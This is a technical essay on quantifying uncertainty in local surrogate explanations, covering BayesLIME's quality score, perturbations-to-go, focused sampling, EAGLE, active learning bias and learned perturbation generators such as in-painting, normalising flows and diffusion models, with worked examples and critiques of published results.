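$$p(\varepsilon \mid \text{data}) \propto \int_0^\infty (\sigma^2)^{-1/2} e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2}\;(\sigma^2)^{-N/2-1} e^{-Ns^2/2\sigma^2}\, d\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \left(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{N s^2}\right)^{-(N+1)/2}$$

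The result is a Student's t distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom, centre zero and scale $s$. Slack and colleagues take its height at zero as their quality score:

$$p(0) = \frac{c_N}{s}, \qquad c_N = \frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{N+1}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{N\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)}$$

A small $s$ means a tall, narrow curve and thus a high score. The factor $c_N$ is 0.375 for four perturbed inputs and approaches 0.399 as $N$ grows. In the two-feature example with outputs 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, the numbers are:

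| | 4 queries | 400 queries | Unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.0172 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| R squared | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Scale $s$ of the error term | 0.237 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Density at zero | 1.58 | 6.26 | 6.91 |
| Probability of an error within ± 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Slack and colleagues write the score as $P(\epsilon=0)$, but it is a probability density, so it can exceed 1, as it does here. The probability of an error of exactly zero is zero for any continuous distribution, so to get a probability we have to choose a range, such as the ± 0.1 in the last row.

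A density also depends on the unit of measurement. If the same black box gives its output in per cent, so that 0.8 becomes 80, the errors become 100 times larger and the density after 400 queries falls from 6.26 to 0.0626. The fit, R squared and the probability of an error within ten percentage points stay the same. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same output scale, so they can't be used to compare a house-price model with a classifier.

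Even when outputs share a scale, a high density does not always mean a useful surrogate. If the output stays between 0 and 0.02 for all perturbed inputs, a surrogate whose coefficients are all zero is never off by more than 0.02. With many queries, its density at zero is at least 20, far above anything in the table, but it explains none of the variation, which R squared would show.

Slack and colleagues also derive the formula only for a proximity weight of 1. Under LIME's kernel, only the original input has that weight, and one query gives the surrogate's exact error there. For an input with a weight of 0.17, as LIME gave earlier to an input with one of ten features on, the same response model puts the density at 41 per cent of the reported score. KernelSHAP's finite weights in that example never exceeded 0.1, so its score applies to no input that the program samples, and comparing it with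 LIME's would be a mistake.

### What the score adds to squared error

For a fixed number of perturbations, $c_N$ is the same for every explanation, so ranking explanations by density amounts to ranking them by $s^2$, which is the weighted squared error plus the ridge penalty, divided by $N$. Slack and colleagues criticise fidelity for relying heavily on implementation details such as the perturbation function. Their score has the same weakness, because it is computed from the same perturbed inputs and weights.

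The differences appear when the number of perturbations varies. With three perturbations, $c_N$ is only 8 per cent below its limit, so it penalises small samples very little. Most of the protection against small samples comes from the ridge penalty. In the example of three perturbed images, least squares had an error of zero, and the density without a penalty would be infinite. With the penalty, BayesLIME's formulas give $s = 0.196$ and a density of 1.87.

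The penalty also explains most of the density's rise from 1.58 to 6.26 in the table. Without the penalty, $s$ would be 0.058 in every column, and the density would rise only from 6.50 to 6.91.

A single density also mixes together how large the errors are and how precisely we know their size, which a user would want to know separately. The posterior of $\sigma^2$ separates them, and we can use it to calculate a 95 per cent credible interval for the typical error $\sigma$. In the two-feature example, this interval runs from 0.14 to 0.68 after four queries and from 0.060 to 0.068 after 400. The exact value, 0.058, lies below both intervals, even though the second is narrow.

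The intervals miss the exact value because the prior ties the importances to $\sigma$, and the actual importances here are roughly five and eight times as large as the typical error. The formula accounts for such large importances partly by raising $\sigma$. This effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of queries, faster than the interval itself, so the interval would eventually include the exact value, but it does not at 400 queries. This estimate therefore understates the fit most when the surrogate fits very well.

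### With unlimited perturbations

Slack and colleagues prove that importance uncertainty and error uncertainty behave differently as queries accumulate. If a coin toss decides each feature, the diagonal entries of $V_\phi$ are approximately $4/(\bar\pi N)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average proximity weight. The variance of each importance is $s^2$ times that entry, so it goes to zero and the importances settle at their target values. The variance of the error term settles at the limit of $s^2$:

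$$s^2 \;\to\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\phi_*^{\top}z\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi_*$ is the list of target values, and the average is over the inputs that the input generator produces. This quantity is the weighted squared misfit of the best linear surrogate. It is zero only if some linear surrogate matches the black box at every one of those inputs. It is 0.0033 in the table and one third in the opening example.

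The proof assumes the black box is a linear rule plus errors that average to zero. The conclusion also holds for a deterministic black box when the draws are random and independent, because weighted least squares chooses $\phi_*$ so that the weighted errors are uncorrelated with every feature.

The name "error uncertainty" would be slightly misleading after unlimited queries. We would then know the size of the misfit exactly, and the remaining spread would describe how the errors differ from one input to another, though not necessarily accurately. In the two-feature example, the errors are 0 or 0.067 in size, so all of them lie within ±0.1, but the limiting bell curve gives a probability of only 0.92 that an error falls in that range.

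### Precision and fit together

Precision and fit can combine in four ways, which call for different responses:

| | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow intervals** | The importances are a fair summary of the black box on inputs like those sampled. | The surrogate is precise but inadequate. More queries will not help. A smaller neighbourhood or a surrogate with interactions might. |
| **Wide intervals** | A linear surrogate may be adequate, but the importances need more queries. With very few queries, the good fit may be an accident too. | The sample is too small, the surrogate is too simple, or both. A moderate number of extra queries should show which. |

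The top right cell is the easiest to misread. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, sensibly measures both fit, using R squared, and stability, using ten repeated runs. But it also takes near-perfect stability as a sign that the surrogate "has found a local linear approximation that works well". The opening example is a counterexample, because its coefficients can become arbitrarily stable while the fit remains terrible.

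Improving the surrogate's fit can make its coefficients less stable, and vice versa. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) ran LIME with different kernel widths on a curve with one input variable. As the kernel widened, the coefficients became more stable and R squared fell. A straight line fits a short stretch of a curve better than a long one, but points spread over a long stretch determine its slope more precisely. OptiLIME lets the user set a desired R squared, such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The kernel width also changes the values being estimated, so this search affects what the explanation describes as well as how stable it is.

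A narrower kernel doesn't always improve the fit. *s-LIME: Reconciling Locality and Fidelity in Linear Explanations* (2022), which is distinct from the S-LIME of Zhou and colleagues, tested several widths on a wine dataset. The surrogate never accounted for more than 60 per cent of the black box's variation, and with a very narrow kernel all its coefficients became zero. The ridge penalty is a likely reason. Visani and colleagues show that it badly distorts LIME's coefficients when the kernel is narrow, and they recommend dropping it. But without the penalty, BayesLIME would lose its main protection against a spuriously perfect fit from a handful of queries, so users would need to choose the number of queries more carefully.

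### A test with masked digits

Slack and colleagues tested their quality score on 31 people, all students or researchers with a background in computer science. They took 15 images of handwritten digits from MNIST that the black box had classified correctly. For each image, they computed explanations with seven numbers of perturbations, from about 3 to about 3,200. They picked one LIME explanation by its fidelity and one BayesLIME explanation by its density at zero, hid the regions each ranked as most important, and asked the participants to name the digit. If an explanation has found the informative regions, hiding them should make the digit harder to recognise.

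Participants were wrong 30.7 per cent of the time with BayesLIME's regions hidden and 25.7 per cent with LIME's. The difference favours BayesLIME, with a p-value of 0.028 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported standard errors are 0.003 for each method, which would give a gap of five percentage points a p-value far below 0.028, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mean something else. Given these problems and the use of only 15 images, the result is suggestive at best.

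The study compares two ways of choosing among explanations. LIME and BayesLIME otherwise produce the same coefficients, so any systematic difference should come from the choice. A plausible reason for BayesLIME's advantage is that fidelity sometimes selected explanations based on very few perturbations, which are easy to fit almost perfectly. If so, always choosing the run with the most perturbations might have worked just as well, but the study did not test this.

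The user study also did not test whether people understand credible intervals or make better decisions with them, since the participants saw only digits with parts hidden. They read the digits themselves, but the explanations are about a neural network. If the network relied on a faint stroke that people ignore, an accurate explanation would have hidden that stroke and scored badly.

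## Using the uncertainty to choose how many perturbations to query, and which

LIME and KernelSHAP leave the number of perturbations to the user. With credible intervals, the user can choose this number by deciding how precise the importances need to be and querying until the intervals are narrow enough. The user can also use the posterior to choose which perturbations to query, because some would narrow the intervals more than others.

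### Perturbations-to-go

Slack and colleagues query a small number $S$ of seed perturbations, then estimate how many more they need for intervals of a given width. They call this estimate perturbations-to-go.

The derivation starts from the posterior variance of one importance, which is about $s^2 (V_\phi)_{ii}$. Suppose an independent coin toss switches each feature on or off. A feature is then on half the time, so the diagonal entries of $Z^{\top}WZ$ are about $\bar\pi N/2$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average proximity weight. Two features are on together a quarter of the time, so the other entries are about $\bar\pi N/4$. Inverting this matrix, and ignoring the ridge penalty, gives

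$$(V_\phi)_{ii} \approx \frac{4}{\bar\pi N}\cdot\frac{d}{d+1}$$

Slack and colleagues write $N+1$ instead of $d+1$ in their appendix, so the last factor approaches 1 when $N$ is large. The error is harmless, because with ten features it raises the estimated number of queries by 10 per cent, and if the surrogate has a constant term, the factor really is 1.

The last step sets the standard deviation of the importance equal to $W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, solves for $N$ and subtracts the seeds:

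$$G = \frac{4 s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,\bigl[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2} - S$$

$s_S^2$ and $\bar\pi_S$ are calculated from the seeds, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the normal multiplier, 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 200 seeds, $s_S^2 = 0.01$, a mean weight $\bar\pi_S = 0.5$ and $W = 0.02$, the squared term $[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)]^2$ is 0.000104. The total is then $0.04/0.000052$, or about 768 queries, so about 568 remain after the seeds.

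Slack and colleagues describe $W$ as the maximum width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. The 568 extra queries therefore give an interval of ± 0.02, which is 0.04 wide. A total width of 0.02 requires setting $W$ to 0.01, which raises the number of extra queries to about 2,870, because halving the width quadruples the total number of queries.

The formula also assumes that the proximity weight doesn't depend on which features are on. For ten features and the LIME width used earlier ($\sigma^2 = 5$), this hardly matters, but with $\sigma^2 = 1$ the true total is about 27 per cent higher than the formula gives. Because the formula assumes independent coin tosses, it also doesn't apply to input generators that tend to change related features together.

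A forecast from very few seeds can be far too high, because the ridge penalty inflates $s^2$ in small samples. In the two-feature example with outputs 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, four queries gave $s^2 = 0.056$. For a half-width of 0.02, the formula then gives a total of about 2,160 queries, although about 140 would be enough. It makes sense to recalculate the forecast as the queries come in.

Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 MNIST images of the digit 4, with 200 seeds and six target widths. Across images, the number of perturbations ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the widest intervals and from 200 to 20,000 for narrower ones, so a single default would waste queries on some images and leave others imprecise. After the predicted number of queries, the average width was close to the target. This confirms the forecast of the width, but the test did not check whether the intervals contain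 the target value.

### Absolute and relative precision

A fixed width like 0.02 suits probabilities, but for house prices the user would need to choose a width in money. Covert and Lee avoid this by stopping KernelSHAP when the largest standard deviation falls below a small fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. With $t = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.2, each standard deviation has to be below 0.002. But when all features matter about equally, the gap is tiny, so the rule requires very high precision to separate features that hardly differ.

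Their forecast of the total uses the same inverse relation between variance and sample size as perturbations-to-go. Over 250 runs, it was also too high at first and became more accurate with more samples. The software package *shapr* (2025) applies a similar rule. It starts with some feature subsets, estimates the variance by bootstrapping, and adds subsets until the variance is small enough. When it explains several predictions at once, it checks the median across them, so some explanations can still miss the threshold. MeLIME also keeps sampling until its feature importances stabilize.

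### Focused sampling

If the forecast is 20,000 queries and the black box is slow, choosing the inputs well becomes attractive. Slack and colleagues' focused sampling is based on the predictive variance, which measures how uncertain the response model is about the black box's answer at an input $z$:

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat y(z)) = \bigl(z^{\top}V_\phi z + 1\bigr)\,s^2\,\frac{N}{N-2}$$

After fitting the surrogate to the seeds, the program draws a batch of random candidates and calculates this variance for each. It then samples some of the candidates with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{var}/\tau)$, queries the black box on them, refits the surrogate and repeats the process. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the sampling favours uncertain candidates. At a very high temperature, every candidate is about equally likely to be chosen.

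The candidates' predictive variances differ only through $z^{\top}V_\phi z$, which varies little compared with the 1 added to it. For example, with ten features, LIME's $\sigma^2 = 5$, no constant term and $s^2 = 0.01$, after 200 perturbations in which each feature is on with probability 1/2, the predictive variance is about 0.0115 for an input with five features on and 0.0109 for one with nine on. The first input is 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as the second at a temperature of 0.001, and over 300 times as likely at 0.0001. The differences also shrink as queries accumulate, so at a fixed temperature focused sampling gradually approaches random sampling.

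Slack and colleagues compared focused and random sampling on 100 ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, choosing 50 queries at a time. The density at zero stabilised within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, but took more than 1,000 with random sampling. I put more weight on their second comparison, because the density depends on which inputs the program has queried, and in this first comparison the two methods query different inputs.

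For the second comparison, they computed reference explanations from 10,000 random perturbations and measured the L1 distance to them, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all features. Focused sampling reached a distance of 0.1 after about 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. With twenty image regions, a distance of 0.1 means an average difference of 0.005 per region.

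They also used this comparison to check whether focused sampling converges to a wrong explanation. The distance was about 0.06 at around 1,000 queries. If the distance at 300 queries were all sampling error, it should have fallen to about 0.055, so there is little sign of bias, although the remaining error could mask a small one.

The evidence on stability is mixed. Slack and colleagues report that focused sampling made explanations 53 per cent more stable on average than LIME's and KernelSHAP's, measured by how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The improvement was not significant for BayesSHAP on the German Credit data. Other researchers later compared repeated explanations of the same input and found BayesLIME slightly less consistent than LIME on three of four tabular datasets.

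### EAGLE

That later comparison comes from Chugh and colleagues, who proposed a different selection rule, EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), in March 2026. EAGLE chooses the query that should most reduce the entropy of the importances. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a normal distribution with covariance proportional to $V_\phi$ it equals $\tfrac12\log|V_\phi|$ plus a constant.

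Querying $z$ adds $\pi_x(z)\,zz^{\top}$ to the inverse of $V_\phi$, whatever the black box returns. A standard identity for determinants then gives the expected information gain:

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{|V_\phi|}{|V_\phi^{\text{new}}|} = \tfrac12\log\bigl(1+\pi_x(z)\,z^{\top}V_\phi z\bigr)$$

The logarithm rises with its argument, so the best query is the one with the largest $\pi_x(z)\,z^{\top}V_\phi z$, the proximity weight times the posterior variance of the surrogate's prediction (in units of $\sigma^2$). Focused sampling leaves out the weight of the candidate, and this is Chugh and colleagues' main objection to it. Continuing with the ten-feature example:

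| Features left on, of ten | Posterior variance $z^{\top}V_\phi z$ | Weight times posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.077 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.124 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.108 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.007 |

Focused sampling ranks an input with three features on above one with nine on, although the regression gives the first only 30 per cent of the second's weight. EAGLE ranks them the other way round. Focused sampling is less efficient in this respect, because a prediction with a low weight does little to narrow the intervals. It still takes some account of locality, since the regression applies the proximity weights when it fits the black box's predictions.

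Chugh and colleagues also prove a bound on the total over $t$ queries, for inputs scaled to length at most 1 and weights of at most 1:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\pi_x(z_s)\,z_s^{\top}V_{\phi,s-1}z_s \;\le\; 2d\log\!\left(1+\frac{t}{d}\right)$$

For twenty features, the bound is about 72 after 100 queries and 130 after 500, so later queries can add much less than early ones. But the proof doesn't use EAGLE's selection rule, so the bound holds for any sequence of queries, including random ones, and is not a reason to prefer EAGLE.

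They also conclude that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows linearly with the number of features $d$. That result assumes the queries cover every direction at a steady rate $\kappa$, which they treat as fixed. But if inputs have length at most 1, $\kappa$ cannot exceed $1/d$, so their bound grows at least as fast as $d^2$.

The experiments are more persuasive. Chugh and colleagues explained 50 inputs from each of six datasets. For each input, they started with 10 seeds, then repeatedly chose the 10 best of 1,000 candidates, up to 500 queries. They measured consistency by the Jaccard similarity of the top five features in repeated runs (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list). They also measured D-efficiency, which shows how much the queries shrank the posterior's volume.

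| Dataset | LIME, similarity | BayesLIME, similarity | EAGLE, similarity | Queries EAGLE needs for BayesLIME's D-efficiency at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 390 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 | 340 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 | 310 |
| MAGIC | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 310 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 380 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 390 |

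EAGLE was more consistent than both on every dataset, although a method with a decision-tree surrogate beat it on COMPAS and one that samples close to the input beat it on ImageNet. On another consistency measure, which combines the signs and ranking of the importances, EAGLE matched BayesLIME's 500-query result with 60 to 240 queries.

D-efficiency is a less independent test because it is essentially the quantity that EAGLE maximises. It depends only on the queried inputs and their weights. Consistency is also limited as a test, because a program that selects similar inputs in every run will tend to produce similar explanations, whether or not they are correct.

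Selecting queries also takes time. With 500 queries on COMPAS, LIME took 0.11 seconds per explanation, EAGLE took 8.2 and BayesLIME took 14.6. Using EAGLE to cut the number of queries from 500 to 250 would save time overall only if each query took more than about 16 milliseconds. A random forest like the one in this test takes far less time per query. Careful selection is more worthwhile for a large image network or a service that charges per query.

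### UnRAvEL and its Gaussian process

An earlier method, UnRAvEL, drops the linear response model. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, modelled the black box with a Gaussian process, the approach that Sacks and his co-authors used for computer simulations. Prasad later co-wrote the EAGLE paper. The program starts from the input being explained, $x_0$, and chooses each new query by

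$$x_n = \arg\max_x \; -\left\|x - x_0 - \frac{\bar\sigma\,\epsilon}{\log n}\right\| + \sigma_n(x)$$

The first term is larger for inputs closer to the point reached from $x_0$ by a random step. This step depends on $\bar\sigma$, the average standard deviation of the features in the training data, and on a random normal number $\epsilon$. It shrinks as $n$ grows, from about $0.43\,\bar\sigma$ at the tenth query to $0.22\,\bar\sigma$ at the hundredth. The second term, $\sigma_n(x)$, is the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the output at $x$. Because the rule combines a distance between inputs with an uncertainty about outputs, their balance depends on how inputs and outputs are scaled.

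A Gaussian process can represent curves and interactions that a linear surrogate misses. UnRAvEL's selection rule partly wastes this advantage, because its queries eventually coincide with $x_0$, and querying the same point again reveals nothing about which features matter. Saini and Prasad regard this repetition as convergence, whereas Chugh and colleagues criticise it as a source of sampling bias.

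Linear surrogates, too, can require many samples when the perturbed inputs are very close to the original. In the theory of Koriche and colleagues, a parameter $\sigma$ sets how tightly the perturbed inputs cluster around the original. The number of samples that guarantees the accuracy of their faster algorithm grows roughly as $e^{2\sigma}$, or about sevenfold each time $\sigma$ increases by 1.

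UnRAvEL can derive importances from its Gaussian process, based on how quickly the output varies along each feature. These importances have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. UnRAvEL can instead fit a linear surrogate to the chosen inputs.

Reports disagree about how stable UnRAvEL is. Saini and Prasad ran it with 100 queries on three classification datasets and got average Jaccard similarities of about 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.48 for LIME. In Chugh and colleagues' tests with 500 queries, it scored between 0.10 and 0.50 and did worse than LIME on all six datasets. Differences between the black boxes may explain part of the disagreement. Saini and Prasad used support vector machines, whose output changes smoothly, while Chugh and colleagues used random forests for tabular data. A forest's output is often constant in a small region, so queries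 bunched around $x_0$ may show no effect of any feature. The black boxes for images were neural networks, so the poor results there must have another explanation.

### When the chosen inputs change the target value

When a program selects which perturbations to query, its queries no longer follow the input generator's distribution, and the target value depends on that distribution. This would make no difference if a linear surrogate matched the black box exactly, because any sufficiently varied inputs would give the same coefficients. Otherwise, the best-fitting surrogate changes with the mix of inputs.

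Statisticians call the resulting error active learning bias. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, for queries chosen by expected information gain, EAGLE's criterion. They fitted a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic to noisy data simulated from a quadratic curve. Only the straight line is too simple for these data. The bias grew as the model's misfit worsened.

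They also point out that in linear regression the best next query does not depend on the outputs so far. EAGLE could therefore choose all its inputs before querying the black box. Focused sampling uses the outputs only through $s^2$, which is the same for every candidate. Neither method can detect that the surrogate fails in a particular region and send more queries there.

The two-feature black box from the beginning, which returns 0.9 when both features are on and 0.1 otherwise, shows how large the bias can be. With LIME's $\sigma = 1$, a constant term and inputs drawn by coin tosses, the target value was 0.58 for each feature. Suppose the program starts with three queries of each on/off combination and then chooses 488 more. Without the ridge penalty, the importances are:

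| How the program chooses its queries | Importance of each feature |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.58 |
| Always the highest predictive variance | 0.40 |
| EAGLE's rule | 0.79 |

If the program always queries the combination with the highest predictive variance, it queries the low-weight combinations more often, until all four have the same total weight. This cancels the proximity weights and gives the same result as an extremely wide kernel. EAGLE's rule never selects the input with both features off, because its weight is too low. The three seed queries of that input soon have almost no influence on the fit, and the surrogate fits the other three combinations nearly perfectly.

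With the ridge penalty, BayesLIME's formulas give 0.77 ± 0.02 for EAGLE's queries. This interval is far from the target value, and further queries would only narrow it around the wrong number. Repeated runs would agree almost perfectly. The example is extreme, with only two features and a strong interaction, but a larger black box could contain the same kind of interaction.

Slack and colleagues' version of focused sampling is less prone to bias, since it chooses at random among the candidates and gradually moves back towards random sampling. That may be why they found so little bias on ImageNet. Because the choice is random, the program can also correct for it by dividing each query's weight in the fit by how much the selection favoured that input. This restores the original mix of inputs on average, but increases the variance when some inputs had a very small chance of selection. The same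 correction wouldn't work for EAGLE, which always takes the top candidates and so gives the others no chance of selection.

Covert and Lee's paired sampling reduces the number of queries KernelSHAP needs. For every feature subset it draws, the program also queries the complement, which keeps only the features that the subset leaves out. KernelSHAP draws a subset and its complement with equal probability, so pairing changes neither the distribution of subsets nor the value being estimated. In their tests on four datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 2.5 to 14, about nine on average. The two inputs in a pair are not independent, however, so a response model that treats them as independent will tend to give intervals that are too wide.

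## Learned generators of realistic perturbed inputs

Focused sampling and EAGLE choose among candidate inputs generated by switching features on or off at random or by adding independent noise. These generators ignore how features go together in real data, so many of the candidates could never occur. Several groups have replaced the generators with models that learn from data what real inputs look like.

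### Independent noise and grey patches

Suppose a table of houses has columns for floor area and number of rooms, with a correlation of 0.9. If the explainer draws the two values independently, about a third of the perturbed rows have a mismatch at least as large as the one found in only 1 in 370 real rows (assuming normal distributions). A black box can behave quite differently on inputs unlike its training data, so its prediction for a very large one-room house may be of little use in explaining its predictions for ordinary houses.

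Grey patches in images cause a similar problem. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020), Agarwal and Nguyen give the example of a freight car that an image network recognised with a probability of 0.832. When they greyed out only parts of the background, the probability fell to 0.003. A surrogate fitted to such outputs would wrongly attribute the car's importance to the background. When they instead filled those parts of the background using an in-painting model, which generates plausible content for holes in an image, the probability was 0.898.

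They also ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 perturbed inputs each. The network labelled about 20.5 per cent of the greyed-out images "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). These three labels would make up only 0.3 per cent if all 1,000 possible labels were equally common. With in-painting, the labels were spread almost evenly.

A fill should also remove the feature it covers, which is a separate requirement from looking realistic. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and checked how often a network still named it correctly. The network named 26.4 per cent of the blurred birds, 13.3 per cent of the grey ones and 8.9 per cent of the in-painted ones. The grey patches kept the bird's shape, which still helped to identify it. Random noise gave the lowest rate, 4.4 per cent, but it doesn't look realistic.

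### Sampling around real data points

MeLIME, the variant of LIME that learns its input generator from the training data, offers a choice of generators. The simplest is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each training point. To explain an input $x^*$, the program finds all training points within a radius $r$ of it, picks one of them at random and adds normal noise:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \tilde x + h\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde x \sim \text{Uniform}\{x_i : d(x_i, x^*) \le r\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

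The radius $r$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how close generated points stay to real ones. If the input lies in a sparse region of the data, a small neighbourhood may contain very few training points, and the generator will then produce near-copies of them.

Botari and colleagues demonstrate the generator on points scattered closely around a spiral, $x_1 = \theta\cos\theta$ and $x_2 = \theta\sin\theta$. They trained a neural network to predict the length of the spiral up to each point, and it reached an R squared of 0.999 on test data. They then explained its prediction at (0, 8), the top of one of the turns. The spiral runs almost horizontally there, so its length depends mainly on $x_1$, and moving one unit to the right shortens it by about one unit. LIME nevertheless gave high importance to $x_2$, while MeLIME gave it to $x_1$, with the correct sign.

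Botari and colleagues blame LIME's perturbed inputs, many of which land off the spiral, where the length has no meaning. The spiral's shape suggests why LIME attributes the prediction to $x_2$ in particular. One turn further in, the spiral crosses the same vertical line at about (0, 1.6), where its length is 2, compared with 32 at the top. A network that interpolates smoothly between the two turns would raise its prediction by almost 5 per unit of $x_2$. LIME's explanation may therefore accurately describe the network's behaviour in the gap, but a user who wants to know how the prediction changes among points that can occur needs a different explanation.

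Kernel density estimates work poorly with many features. Noise of width $h$ in each of $d$ features moves a point by about $h\sqrt d$, which is $28h$ for a digit image of 784 pixels, and the noise is again independent from pixel to pixel. MeLIME's second generator therefore starts with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the training data vary most. It then draws the new point in the space of those directions and maps it back to the original features. The user sets the number of directions or the share of the variation they must cover. The method preserves correlations such as the one between floor area and rooms, but it could not fit data that lie along a spiral, because the directions are straight.

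MeLIME used this second generator to explain a random forest's output for one flower in the Iris data, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers. It gave the most importance to petal length and width, which separate the two species in question. LIME's explanation was roughly right, but its surrogate's output differed from the black box's by about 0.12, compared with at most 0.04 for MeLIME. Each of the two demonstrations covers a single input, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

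### Moving in latent space

For images, MeLIME uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its latent variables, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. MeLIME encodes the original image, adds a random number between $-r$ and $r$ to each latent variable, and decodes the result. A small change to the latent variables can thicken a stroke or close a loop, which changes many pixels together. The radius $r$ is in latent units, so the same $r$ may alter one image slightly and another a great deal.

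A normalising flow makes the mapping exactly reversible. It is a chain of invertible functions that turns an image into a list of latent variables of the same size, and training shapes the chain so that the latent variables of real images follow a normal distribution. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, perturb an image by mixing its latent variables $z$ with random ones $z^*$ drawn from that distribution:

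$$\tilde z = (1-\lambda)\odot z + \lambda \odot z^*, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathcal{N}(0.5,\ 0.3^2)$$

Here $\odot$ means that each latent variable gets its own mixing share $\lambda$. On average, half of the original value remains, and the mean and spread of $\lambda$ set the size of the neighbourhood. If $z$ and $z^*$ both have variance 1, the mixture has variance $2(0.5^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.68$. The perturbed images therefore lie somewhat closer to the centre of the latent space than real ones and may look slightly too average. Flows also have limits as image generators, which Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Flowing Backwards*, trace to the standard training objective because it gives poor representations of what an image contains.

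Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step. Ademi and colleagues use a variant in which adding the noise involves no randomness, so the same steps in reverse restore almost exactly the original image. They then make the return journey slightly random. One step back, from the noisier image $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-s_t^2}\;\hat\varepsilon + s_t\,\varepsilon$$

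Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, $\hat x_0$ is the clean image implied by that estimate, and $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the clean image remains at step $t$. The size $s_t$ of the fresh noise is proportional to a setting $\eta$. Setting $\eta = 0$ reproduces the original image, and larger values produce images that differ more from it. Ademi and colleagues take 50 steps in each direction with $\eta = 0.4$.

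Kim's *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* also explains black boxes with a diffusion model, but uses it to estimate the gradient of the black box's output along directions that keep the image realistic. The estimate needs only the black box's outputs.

### In-painting

A flow or diffusion model changes the whole image at once, so no feature is simply on or off. In-painting keeps LIME's on/off features by masking the regions that are off and using a model to fill them with content that fits the rest of the image. LIME's regression stays the same, and the share of masked regions sets the size of the neighbourhood.

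The results depend heavily on the in-painter. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) put a recent one, LaMa, into LIME and compared the perturbed images with real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a standard image network computes. Lower scores are better. LaMa scored 6.7, and LIME's default, which fills each region with its mean colour, scored 30.5. DeepFill, the older in-painter that Agarwal and Nguyen had used, did worse than the default, scoring 56.5. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) points out more generally that a generator with a wrong model of the data produces unrealistic images.

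The distance measures only how realistic the perturbed images are. Lindl and colleagues made these images from the same 10,000 photographs they used as the reference, so an in-painter that perfectly restored every hidden object would get a distance close to zero even though it removed nothing. LaMa sometimes restores hidden objects. In one photograph, the mask left slivers of three rose hips visible at its edge, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from them. Widening each mask by a few pixels hides such traces.

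They also tested the explanations on 100 photographs by cropping each image to the regions marked as important. A good explanation allows a small crop that the network still recognises. LaMa with masks widened by three pixels did best. On average, its advantage over LIME was equivalent to a crop about 17 per cent smaller at the same probability, which is modest compared with the differences between images. Widening the masks by eight pixels reduced the advantage, perhaps because wide masks also cover neighbouring regions.

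Large objects cause a more basic difficulty. Suppose an object covers $k$ regions, the in-painter restores it whenever any of them is visible, and losing it lowers the output by 0.8. With coin tosses and equal weights, the importance of each region is 0.8 times the chance that all the others are off:

$$\phi_i = 0.8 \times 2^{-(k-1)}$$

That is 0.4 for two regions but 0.05 for five, so an object that determines the output can look unimportant. Masking more regions at a time helps, but it moves the perturbed images further from the original.

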